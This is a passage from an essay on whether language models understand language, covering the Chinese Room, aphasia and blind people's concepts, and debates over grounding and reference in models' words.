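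Here Searle again relies on what the man doesn't know. The robot's word for "hamburger" might be reliably connected to hamburgers whether or not anyone inside has noticed. If the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands, it doesn't settle whether the robot does either. However, the robot reply doesn't support the view that a mapping from Chinese to Chinese could be enough for understanding, because its premise is that the original room didn't understand.

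Another proposal is a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man running this simulation with water pipes, whose connections match those between the neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could instead imagine all the firings. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

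Whether this is right depends on what kind of thing understanding is. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, so if understanding is like a storm, Searle is right to want more than the pattern. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and if understanding is like calculation, the pattern is enough. The pipes don't help to decide this, because neurons seen up close look just as unlikely to produce understanding.

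Searle accepts that Martians made of something other than neurons might have minds, and he says this is a matter for experiment. But he doesn't say which property of the brain produces a mind, so an experimenter wouldn't know what to look for in a Martian. For the same reason, we have no independent way to check his claim that programs lack that property.

Choi attacks the premise that form doesn't suffice for content more directly, as Rapaport did by other means. Choi argues that in any subject where we can specify the correct outputs, the right arrangement of operations is enough to produce them, and that meaning in that subject just is this arrangement. Searle already accepts that the right arrangement gives correct answers, since his room gives them from the start, but he doubts that they mean anything to whatever produces them. Defining meaning as the arrangement would remove this doubt,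 but Choi gives Searle no reason to accept that definition.

### What a trained network does instead

Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, as Block's team did, or its rules, as Schank's group did. Still, a model might store a lot of its training text and retrieve it. Millière and Buckner recommend starting with the hypothesis that a language model is no more than Block's machine and testing whether the evidence refutes it. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when researchers assign the labels at random, so that there is no rule to learn.

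But language models do more than memorise. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue records of Othello games, given only as lists of moves. When the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data and tested the model on games of every kind, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for a model trained on the full data. A plain lookup table would have had no entry for many of those positions.

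In another case, researchers watched a network learn modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the network first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and then discarded what it had memorised. Someone who looked only at its answers to the training sums would have seen no difference between the early stage and the late one.

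A critic can propose a fuzzier table, which finds the closest stored entry when there is no exact match. Yetman's example is a translator that compares pairs of letters. It has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so it correctly returns the French *chaton*. Yetman says that such a system already represents features of its input and so isn't a rival to explanations that mention representations. That may be so, but it would be poor understanding. If the translator has no entry for "mitten", it will also translate that as *chaton*, because "mitten" shares even more pairs with "kitten". Translating a new word correctly is therefore weak evidence of understanding until we know which new words the system gets wrong.

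*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) adapts Searle's Chinese Room to language models by giving the man only a dictionary that lists how often one word follows another. The example illustrates a real worry that a system could write plausible sentences without any model of causes or of other people's intentions. But it doesn't describe how language models work. A dictionary based on just the previous 20 words would need 10⁸⁰ entries for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, about one for every atom in the observable universe, and language models use thousands of words of context.

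### Does the room still apply?

Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026) calls the Chinese Room an "implementation-dependent thought experiment". The trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, is just as troubling with a driverless car instead of a trolley. In Kim's view, the Chinese Room, by contrast, is convincing only because we picture a man turning pages. That picture assumes that somebody wrote the rules and fixed them beforehand, and that the symbols have no relations except those the book states. It also assumes that the system has no access to what it is processing, so the man can't tell a question about feelings from one about geography.

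Kim argues that both assumptions fail for trained networks. These networks develop their own rules, as the network that learned modular addition did, and they place words in a space where similar words lie close together, often in arrangements that match across models. There is also some evidence that they have limited access to their own states. When a researcher altered models' internal activity to represent a concept such as telescopes, the best model reported the right concept about 20 per cent of the time. But other researchers tested 21 open models for special access to their own knowledge of language and found none.

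Kim therefore separates three dimensions of understanding: how far a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how far it can report on those states, and whether it has experiences. The room scores high only on experience, because it contains a conscious man. Language models score well on structure and a little on self-report, and Kim leaves their score on experience open.

Giving the room a score near zero for structure is odd. Searle's room answers questions as well as a native speaker, so its rulebook must lead the man to the right answer when someone asks whether rivers run up mountains or down them. A finite rulebook can do this for every such question only if its rules reflect how mountains and rivers are related, even though the man doesn't notice these relations. Kim says that "mountain" and "river" bear no systematic relation to each other in the rulebook, but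 a room with such a rulebook couldn't answer as well as Searle's does.

Searle's defenders can also point out that he never tied the argument to one kind of program. He wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. A trained network running on a digital computer is also a program, a very long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Training is another program, which adjusts the numbers. The man in the room could do all of this on paper and know no more Chinese at the end than before. It would take him a very long time. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one a second, without sleep, he would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token.

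So the premises cover language models as fully as they covered Schank's programs, and Kim accepts that the argument's formal structure may survive. But the main support for the premise that form doesn't suffice for content was the man's ignorance, and a man doing sums for 6,000 years wouldn't know what they were for whether or not the system understood Chinese.

Block took a position between Searle and his critics. He thought that some systems run by little people shuffling symbols would be intelligent and others wouldn't, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours. This is easy to check for Block's own machine, which consists of only four steps, but hard for a trained network, because no programmer chose its weights and someone has to find out what they do.

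## Human cases where fluency and comprehension come apart

Block's machine and Searle's room are thought experiments that nobody will ever carry out, but brain damage sometimes leaves a real person able to produce clear, grammatical speech with hardly any sign of understanding it. Such cases can show which of a speaker's abilities can exist without the others.

### Repeating without understanding

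In 1968 the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a woman who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. The gas had damaged most of her cortex on both sides but spared the areas traditionally associated with speech and the nerve fibres connecting them. Whitaker, in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, reports that she never started a conversation, answered a question or showed that she understood what anyone said to her. Yet she could greet people and repeat their words with normal pronunciation. If someone gave her the first line of a song or proverb, she finished it. She even learned songs from the radio that were written after she fell ill.

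When Whitaker presented the case, a listener asked how anyone had got the patient to repeat things if she couldn't respond to speech. Whitaker answered that she did respond spontaneously to various remarks. Once, when told "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies". Someone who heard only this exchange might have thought she was being witty.

When she repeated a sentence, she was computing the identity map, like the toy parrot. Her completions resemble Block's table on a tiny scale, since the start of a familiar phrase brought up the rest. A human brain can apparently do both with little or no comprehension. She had learned English in the ordinary way, so most of her speech could date from a time when she understood it. The new songs can't, although she probably already knew most of the words in them.

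She did understand some things. Introducing a reprint of the paper, Geschwind (1974) wrote that perhaps its most important conclusion was that comprehension is not a single ability, because she could tell some things apart but not others. He mentioned other patients who can't answer questions or move an arm or leg on request, but who respond very well to "sit down" or "stand up". A doctor who only asked them questions would conclude that they understood no speech.

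Neurologists call the woman's condition mixed transcortical aphasia, a form of language loss caused by brain damage. People with it say little unprompted, understand little and struggle to name things, but can still repeat what they hear. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man who could not follow simple commands after a stroke. A month after an operation, he still understood poorly, but he repeated whole sentences fluently and sometimes parroted the examiner's comments. *Language as a Threat* describes "Mrs. A", a mathematics professor who had a stroke. She understood almost nothing she heard, but she sang familiar songs with the right words and tune.

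Such cases are very rare. *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* (López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) cites a Lausanne study that found 4 among 1,200 stroke patients, and three other studies that found none among 728 people with aphasia. The cause is disputed. Geschwind and his colleagues thought the damage had cut the speech areas off from the rest of the cortex. But the condition has also followed single strokes, including some that damaged the speech areas themselves, so in some patients the right half of the brain may do the repeating. López-Barroso and colleagues suggest that damage to the networks that normally hold back automatic responses also contributes. If so, other people's words may prompt all of us to repeat them or complete familiar phrases, and most of us suppress these responses.

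The four patients López-Barroso and colleagues studied repeated real words better than made-up ones, so they weren't just copying sounds, although three of them had recovered much of their language by the time of the study. According to *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective*, people with aphasia still want to communicate. Their echoes may therefore be failed attempts to reply, unlike a toy parrot's.

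### The French Scrabble champion

Nigel Richards, an English speaker with no brain damage, won the French-language Scrabble world championship in July 2015 without speaking French. DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015) reports that he beat 74 other players. He had begun memorising the French Scrabble dictionary only in late May, according to WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015). His friend Liz Fagerlund, a former president of the New Zealand Scrabble Association, said he wouldn't know what the words meant and probably couldn't hold a conversation in French. He later won the Spanish title too. ABC News' *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world* reports that he lost only one of his 24 games, while the runner-up, who does speak Spanish, won 18.

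Scrabble players score points by arranging lettered tiles into words from an official list. To win, Richards needed only to know which strings of letters were French words and how to place them well. He didn't need to know that *chien* and *chat* are both animals, recognise a dog, or use either word in a sentence. The only evidence that he knew no meanings is his friend's opinion, and he could surely have guessed some, because *table* and *nation* mean roughly the same in French as in English.

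Winning at French Scrabble is normally good evidence that someone speaks French. But Richards had memorised the word list, so his win is no better evidence than the exam answers of a pupil who saw the questions beforehand.

### Defining without naming, and naming without defining

A person who can say what a kettle is can usually also recognise one. Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence might therefore separate two kinds of task without separating two abilities. Brain damage offers a way to check, because if each can survive the loss of the other, they probably depend on partly different processes. Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*, review patients of both kinds. Here are three of them, with the percentage of answers each got right:

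| Patient | Naming things by sight | Choosing the picture that fits a word | Tasks with words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB | 45.5 | 70 if the pictures were similar, otherwise 100 | 100 (matching words to definitions and to related words) |
| ORL | 95–100 | 66 | 12 (word association) |
| A patient with Alzheimer's disease | 100 | 98 | 79 and 67 (naming from two kinds of definition) |

Healthy people scored 98 to 99 per cent on one kind of definition and 87 to 97 per cent on the other.

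JB could match every definition to its word but could name fewer than half the things he was shown. That looks like inferential competence without much referential competence. However, Marconi and colleagues give JB as an example of optic aphasia, a difficulty naming things by sight. People with optic aphasia can typically show with a gesture what a thing is for, and can name it if they touch it or hear it. Someone who can't name a kettle on sight but can name it when she picks it up has lost one route from the thing to the word, but she still has a connection between the word and kettles.

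The opposite pattern is much rarer. ORL, a woman with a tumour in the left frontal lobe, named nearly everything she saw but could hardly connect one word with another. She resembles Harnad's child, for whom "horse" is still only a label. One explanation is that her brain could still link the sight of a thing to its name without using what she knew about it. But she also scored only 48 per cent at matching pictures with other pictures, so she may have lost knowledge of the things as well as the words.

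Two parts of referential competence, naming a picture and picking the picture that matches a word, can be impaired separately. One patient, KR, had great difficulty naming animals but always picked the right picture for a word. Another, DT, named nine pictures out of ten, but when an examiner showed DT two pictures and asked for one of them, DT named both and pointed at random.

Marconi and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 healthy Italian speakers during four tasks. In two of them, participants named what a picture showed or chose which of three pictures fitted a word. In the other two, which used only words, they chose the most closely related of three words or named something from its definition. *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan* gives an example of a definition from a similar experiment, "Animal from which we obtain honey".

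All four tasks activated a large common network. The tasks with only words produced additional activity, mainly in language areas on the left side of the brain. In the picture tasks, no additional activity passed the same whole-brain statistical test. The researchers then examined the right fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that they had selected beforehand because earlier studies had found that it responded more to pictures than to words. They found about twice as much activity there during the picture tasks. This extra activity may therefore come from looking at pictures, not from connecting words with what the pictures show. A fairer comparison would put an irrelevant picture next to each definition.

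The patients are better evidence than the scans that these abilities can separate, but none of the three both defined words perfectly and lacked any connection to the things the words stand for.

### What people born blind know about colour and sight

People blind from birth have never had the experiences that sighted people connect with words like "yellow" and "sparkle". John Locke argued in 1690 that no amount of explanation would enable such a person to understand colour. He thought a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding the word, supposing that it described how they feel.

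Experiments suggest that Locke was too pessimistic. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared what verbs of seeing, touching, shining and sounding meant to 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people. The two groups largely agreed on which verbs of seeing were similar in meaning. Both treated staring as intense and prolonged, peeking as brief, and a flash as brighter and less steady than a glow. Other researchers have found that young blind children know that a person can look without seeing and that only the eyes can perceive colours.

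Blind people can also reason about colour. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color understand it same way sighted people* (2021) describes a study by Marina Bedny and others at Johns Hopkins University. Blind participants understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This takes more than memorising that bananas are yellow, because it requires some idea of why things have the colours they do. Blind people may even learn from talk some associations that seem to come from seeing. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

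The differences are clearer when researchers ask about particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with animal names in Braille or print. Another 35 sighted people took part online. Everyone ordered some animals by size and others by height. The average orders were nearly identical across the groups, but individual blind participants varied more. Their agreement with the online group's order averaged 50 per cent for size and 30 per cent for height, compared with 81 and 62 per cent for the sighted people in the laboratory.

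Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, and then described each pile. The agreement figures below are correlations between the blind and sighted groups' piles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The figures for ease of description are higher when sighted people used fewer different words and agreed more about them.

| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted | Ease of description |
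|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people consistently put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos. The blind group's piles for colour showed no such pattern.

Colour is the easiest of the three to put into words, so Kim and colleagues had expected the opposite result if blind people mainly remember what sighted people tell them. They concluded that blind people work out an animal's appearance from other things they know about it. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. Similarly, the blind participants treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inference works badly for colour, because people can't infer that a swan is white from knowing that it is a bird.

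*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a published reply, disputes part of this. A fact can be easy to put into words and still rarely come up. Sighted people seldom tell each other that swans are white, so a blind person who remembered every description she heard might still not learn it. The poor results for colour therefore don't rule out learning from descriptions. The bats are still evidence of inference, since nobody is likely to have told all the participants how to sort them.

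Knowing a fact about colour is also different from using it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar objects were, even if they could correctly say that bananas are yellow. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* people, blind participants knew much of what sighted participants knew but listed fewer perceptible features of animals.

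A blind woman therefore understands "red" in many of the ways a sighted woman does. She knows that it is a colour, that it is more like orange than like blue, and that she would need a sighted person to tell her whether her coat is red. She can't apply the word by looking, but this gap in her competence is much smaller than Locke supposed.

None of this shows that a person could learn a language from words alone. People born blind hear, touch and move around. They can learn most shapes by handling things, and they know from hearing what it is like for one sense to detect what the others can't. They also grow up among people who answer their questions about things they can all touch. Even Helen Keller had touch, smell and a teacher. In Harnad's terms, all of them have directly grounded many words and can use those to understand descriptions of what they can't perceive.

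Blind people might even understand colour words through their other senses. Locke reported a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers this possibility and describes a brain-imaging study in which people compared colour words. The similarity of the colours affected activity in a visual area in sighted people, but in language-related areas in blind people, which suggests that blind people rely more on language than on a substitute for sight. For words such as "flash" and "sparkle", however, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large differences between blind and sighted people anywhere in the cortex, and no sign that sighted people used their early visual areas to understand such words.

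### Conversation without comprehension

The patients who repeat without understanding can't hold a conversation. People with Wernicke's aphasia sound more as if they could, because they talk fluently and pronounce their words well, but they have lost much of their ability to understand speech. *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language, Depression, Memory* explains that their speech is often unintelligible because they keep choosing the wrong words. A stranger who didn't know their language might think they were talking normally, but someone who spoke it and asked them for directions would soon notice the problem.

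Some developmental conditions are harder to classify. Some children with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, talk readily in well-formed sentences, but they rely on stock phrases, wander off the point and use words they can't explain. Clinicians have called this "cocktail party" speech. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are often talkative and can seem more capable in conversation than they are at reasoning or finding their way around. Listeners can easily overestimate how much people in either group understand. But both groups understand much everyday speech, and many people with Williams syndrome know what a large number of words mean. Their conversation also tends to go wrong where their understanding is weak, for example when the topic becomes abstract.

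There seems to be no established case of a person who could answer unforeseen questions sensibly, on any subject, while understanding nothing. Doctors could have missed such a case, because they judge comprehension partly by the answers people give and might never suspect a patient whose answers were always good. But they also ask patients to point to things and pick things up, and they would quickly notice a patient who talked sensibly about hammers but could never pick one out by sight, touch or sound.

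The lack of such cases is a good reason to trust conversation as a sign of understanding in people. People apparently can't keep giving suitable replies for long after they lose comprehension, probably because they use comprehension to produce them. We can't learn from human patients whether anything else has to produce its replies in the same way.

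## Do the words of a language model refer to anything?

A language model that takes in and produces only text can't pick out a hammer, as doctors ask their patients to do. It may write sensibly about hammers at length, but some critics say that the word "hammer" refers to nothing when the model uses it, and that its sentences have meaning only for the people who read them.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

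The best-known argument for this view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for "natural language understanding"). They distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form with communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve with their words. Bender and Koller write it as a relation

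*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents. It consists of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. "Open the window!" pairs with the aim of getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it, which often takes more than knowing the words. If a photographer asks a woman to "do a Napoleon", she has to guess that he wants her to tuck a hand inside her coat.

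A system trained only to predict text receives expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices patterns in the signals and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They argue that the octopus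 can't help, because helping would require it to connect the words with real things.

### How the prediction fared

The end of the story illustrates Bender and Koller's prediction that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test. They gave the bear scenario to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", which they thought no pure language model could do, and its answers included seven, six, ten and five.

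Later models proved them wrong. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (April 2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and that models trained on text alone could do simple mathematics. Chatbots in late 2026 give sensible advice about bears and solve problems far harder than three plus five. Bender and Koller had reasoned that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always find new things to talk about. But a network can also learn a general method from examples, as the one that learned modular addition did.

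Bender and Koller also pointed to children, who don't learn a language just by overhearing it. Toddlers pick up a new word from someone who is looking at the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but language models have learned to use words fluently from text, without anyone pointing at objects to explain it. Children are therefore a poor guide to what a machine can learn to do.

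One could still say that good advice about bears doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller reasoned this way about translation, writing that if programs learned to translate accurately without any paired texts, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is plausible, since translation can be done with a manual. But someone who says the same each time a program succeeds at a task is no longer making predictions and has become one of Trott's axiomatic rejecters.

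However well the octopus answers, it couldn't pick out a coconut if someone laid one in front of it with some other objects. Bender and Koller describe a purer version of this test, which involves training a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. We then show the model a photograph and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They agree that the test is ridiculously unfair, but say that is their point, because the training leaves out what the model would need.

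Text contains some of the information a model would need to connect words to things. The way people use colour words reflects how the colours are related, so "red" and "orange" appear in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words. It had apparently learned from text how the colours are related, and although a few examples were enough to connect those relations to the codes, it did need them.

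So a text-only model lacks referential competence, at least the kind a person shows by pointing. Its word "coconut" might still refer to coconuts, because whether a word stands for a thing is a separate question from whether the speaker can find that thing.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the most famous name for the criticism. They meant that the models string together pieces of language according to probabilities, without any connection to meaning. In a 2025 book, Bender and Alex Hanna wrote that such models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent".

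Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls this an insult to people's intelligence and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting. That is a weak reply, since people also became attached to ELIZA. Lupyan's informal experiment is better evidence. People and GPT-5 tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins" and "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle". Participants found the model's sentences about as meaningless as the human ones. A parrot couldn't do this, because avoiding sense so thoroughly requires some command of what normally makes sense.

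The word "parrot" makes two charges against language models, that they only recombine phrases from their training data and that they don't mean anything by them. Lupyan answers the first charge and sums up the answer as "What counts is use!" Bender and Koller had already replied to this slogan. They take "use" to mean what people do with words in the world, such as getting a window opened, and not how words are distributed in a collection of texts. GPT-5's skill with nonsense doesn't show whether its word "velvet" refers to velvet.

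### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may well refer to things. Their argument relies on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what the speaker knows. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view influential in the 1970s.

Suppose Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This is false, because Gödel proved it. Luke believes the sentence and texts it to a friend. His message is about Peano, which is why it is false. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Luke can refer to Peano because the writer he read got the name from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano.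 Now suppose some ants wandering through sand happen to trace the same sentence. No such chain leads to their pattern, and it isn't about anybody.

Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and later produces it. Mandelkern and Linzen think the critics wrongly treat the model's training text as bare shapes, like the pattern in the sand. People wrote the text and used its words to refer. The words have this history even if the model cannot find out about it, just as Luke doesn't know that his only belief about Peano is really true of Gödel.

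This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They deny that a model could learn the relation between words and things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words stand in that relation, and they think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

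If externalists are right, a mapping from English to itself can't determine what its words refer to. Rapaport's second Helen Keller lives on a planet like Putnam's Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a different liquid that resembles water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have written exactly the same texts as people here. Two models trained in the same way, one on their texts and one on ours, would then compute the same function. Yet "water" would refer to water in the sentences of the model trained on our texts and to the other liquid in the sentences of the model trained on theirs, because the texts came from different planets.

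Externalism also requires very little for words to refer. A photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano too, and the toy parrot's recording of "What is a kettle?" is about kettles. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything with them, and they discuss only the words.

Inheritance works less well for new names. Suppose a model proves a minor theorem and names it "the kettle lemma". Nobody has used that name before, so it has no history to inherit. Perhaps it refers because the model introduced it with a description whose words have histories, as the detective did with "Jack the Ripper". But the detective meant to name someone, and it is less clear that a model can mean to do anything.

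### Bats, boots and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a language model can't have the intentions its sentences need to have literal meaning. Their main evidence that meaning depends on intention comes from words with more than one meaning. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the equipment. But most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention must settle what "bat" means here, even though her listeners naturally interpret it differently.

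A speaker's intentions also seem to determine what she says in other cases. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. If Malik is a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no intentions to settle such matters, so there is no fact about what it has said.

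Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about these sentences, "A bat is stuck in the window" would be ambiguous, with two candidate meanings and nothing to determine which it has. It would not be meaningless, like the pattern in the sand. To reach their stronger conclusion, they argue that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that only speakers' intentions and other attitudes can determine which one is in use. Externalists can answer that a model's text belongs to English for the same reason Luke's does, because it derives from English speakers' use of the language.

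A recorded announcement that the train to Leeds is late is about a train, although the loudspeaker intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the announcement gets its meaning from the railway staff. They couldn't say this about a chatbot's reply, because nobody planned that sentence. Still, something inside a language model often determines which kind of bat it is writing about. If the model has been writing about caves, its vector for "bat" will reflect this, and it will go on to mention wings rather than handles. Its readers might even misunderstand it, as Sita's listeners misunderstood her.

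Whether such a state counts as an intention depends on what an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that referring to Peano can't require the intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. It also can't require explicit thoughts about one's linguistic community, because most people never have any. It might still require an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which we readily attribute to small children. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness, or goals of one's own, will probably deny that it could.

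### Vectors and what they track

One could also look for a connection with the world inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's vectors are ever about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns in text. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and they find that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or an internal state with |
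|---|---|
| Referential | the thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | internal records of seeing, touching and moving |
| Relational | other words |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation takes it to mean |
| Epistemic | stored facts, such as those in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because every other kind, including the sensorimotor grounding Harnad proposed, connects one representation with another. Linking the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse helps only if something makes it an image *of* horses.

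According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state is about something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries this information. Only a state selected in this way can be in error. Smoke without a fire is not an error, because smoke was not selected to indicate fire. But some cells in the visual part of the brain were selected to detect edges because this helped our ancestors, so when such a cell becomes active without an edge, its activity is an error.

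Models can meet the condition about information indirectly, because people's sentences about uranium depend on what uranium is like. Most people know about uranium only through other people's words too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the training that follows text prediction can meet the condition about selection. Human raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and the training strengthens whatever in the model helps it produce highly ranked answers. Success then depends on facts about the world, not only on which word comes next. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. A model trained to predict moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces because this improves its predictions.

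The raters are the weak point in this argument, because they can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them believe that bulls hate the colour red, training will favour that answer, although it is false. The function of the model's states might therefore be to track what raters accept rather than what is true, though the two usually coincide. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that parents also correct children according to their own beliefs, and we don't conclude that a child's word "bull" is about her parents' opinions. However, the child may also learn about bulls by encountering them. Developers can avoid relying on raters' opinions for some tasks, for instance by rewarding a program only if it runs correctly, but this ties the model's states more closely to programs and numbers than to bulls.

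Coelho Mollo and Millière later discussed their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* in a blog post of the same title. One reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. They would agree, since they say explicitly that a system can have states that are about things without having a mind or understanding language. They also suggest that what a model's states track may not match human concepts, because its training differs so much from a human life. For example, a state that helps a model write about dogs might track something people have no word for.

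### Meaning without reference, and meaning on loan

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that meaning has to connect words with something outside the system. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected that assumption in 2022, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They use conceptual-role semantics, which bases meaning on the relations among internal states. They think language models have many of the right relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's grasp of "and" or "therefore" might be as meaningful as any grasp of those words can be. But they object that relations aren't enough for "dog", because countless networks of relations would be equally coherent, and something outside the network has to make one of them fit our world. Putnam's permutation argument supports this objection.

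Another way to do without grounding is to treat understanding as a skill. In *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, Gubelmann argues that a being understands a language if it can carry out a wide range of linguistic tasks about as well as people do and can adapt by itself to new ones. Memorizing answers or relying on shallow tricks doesn't count as having this skill. Gubelmann thinks understanding requires nothing more, such as experience or a special relation between words and things. In late 2022, Gubelmann thought that no existing system met this standard but that similar ones might. Models have become much more flexible since then, so anyone who accepts the standard now has a strong case that some of them understand English.

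Gubelmann later argued that people's feedback during training also brings models into practices governed by norms, in which an answer can be right or wrong. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reply in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that people use models within such practices, but the models don't take part in them. Taking part would mean making claims, giving reasons for them and answering for them if they were false. Rewards in training only change a model's parameters, and the model doesn't treat them as reasons that it could accept or reject.

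Floridi and colleagues think that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. For a question *h*, they let *P*_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and *P*_AI(*h*) the set that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*).

If someone asks what plants need for photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer even though it omits water, but adding "soil" would make it unsound because no reliable text supports that. One diagram of how answers are produced has an arrow for experience from people to the world, but none from the model to the world. The model works only with texts by people who have already connected the words with things, so its words are parasitic in Harnad's sense.

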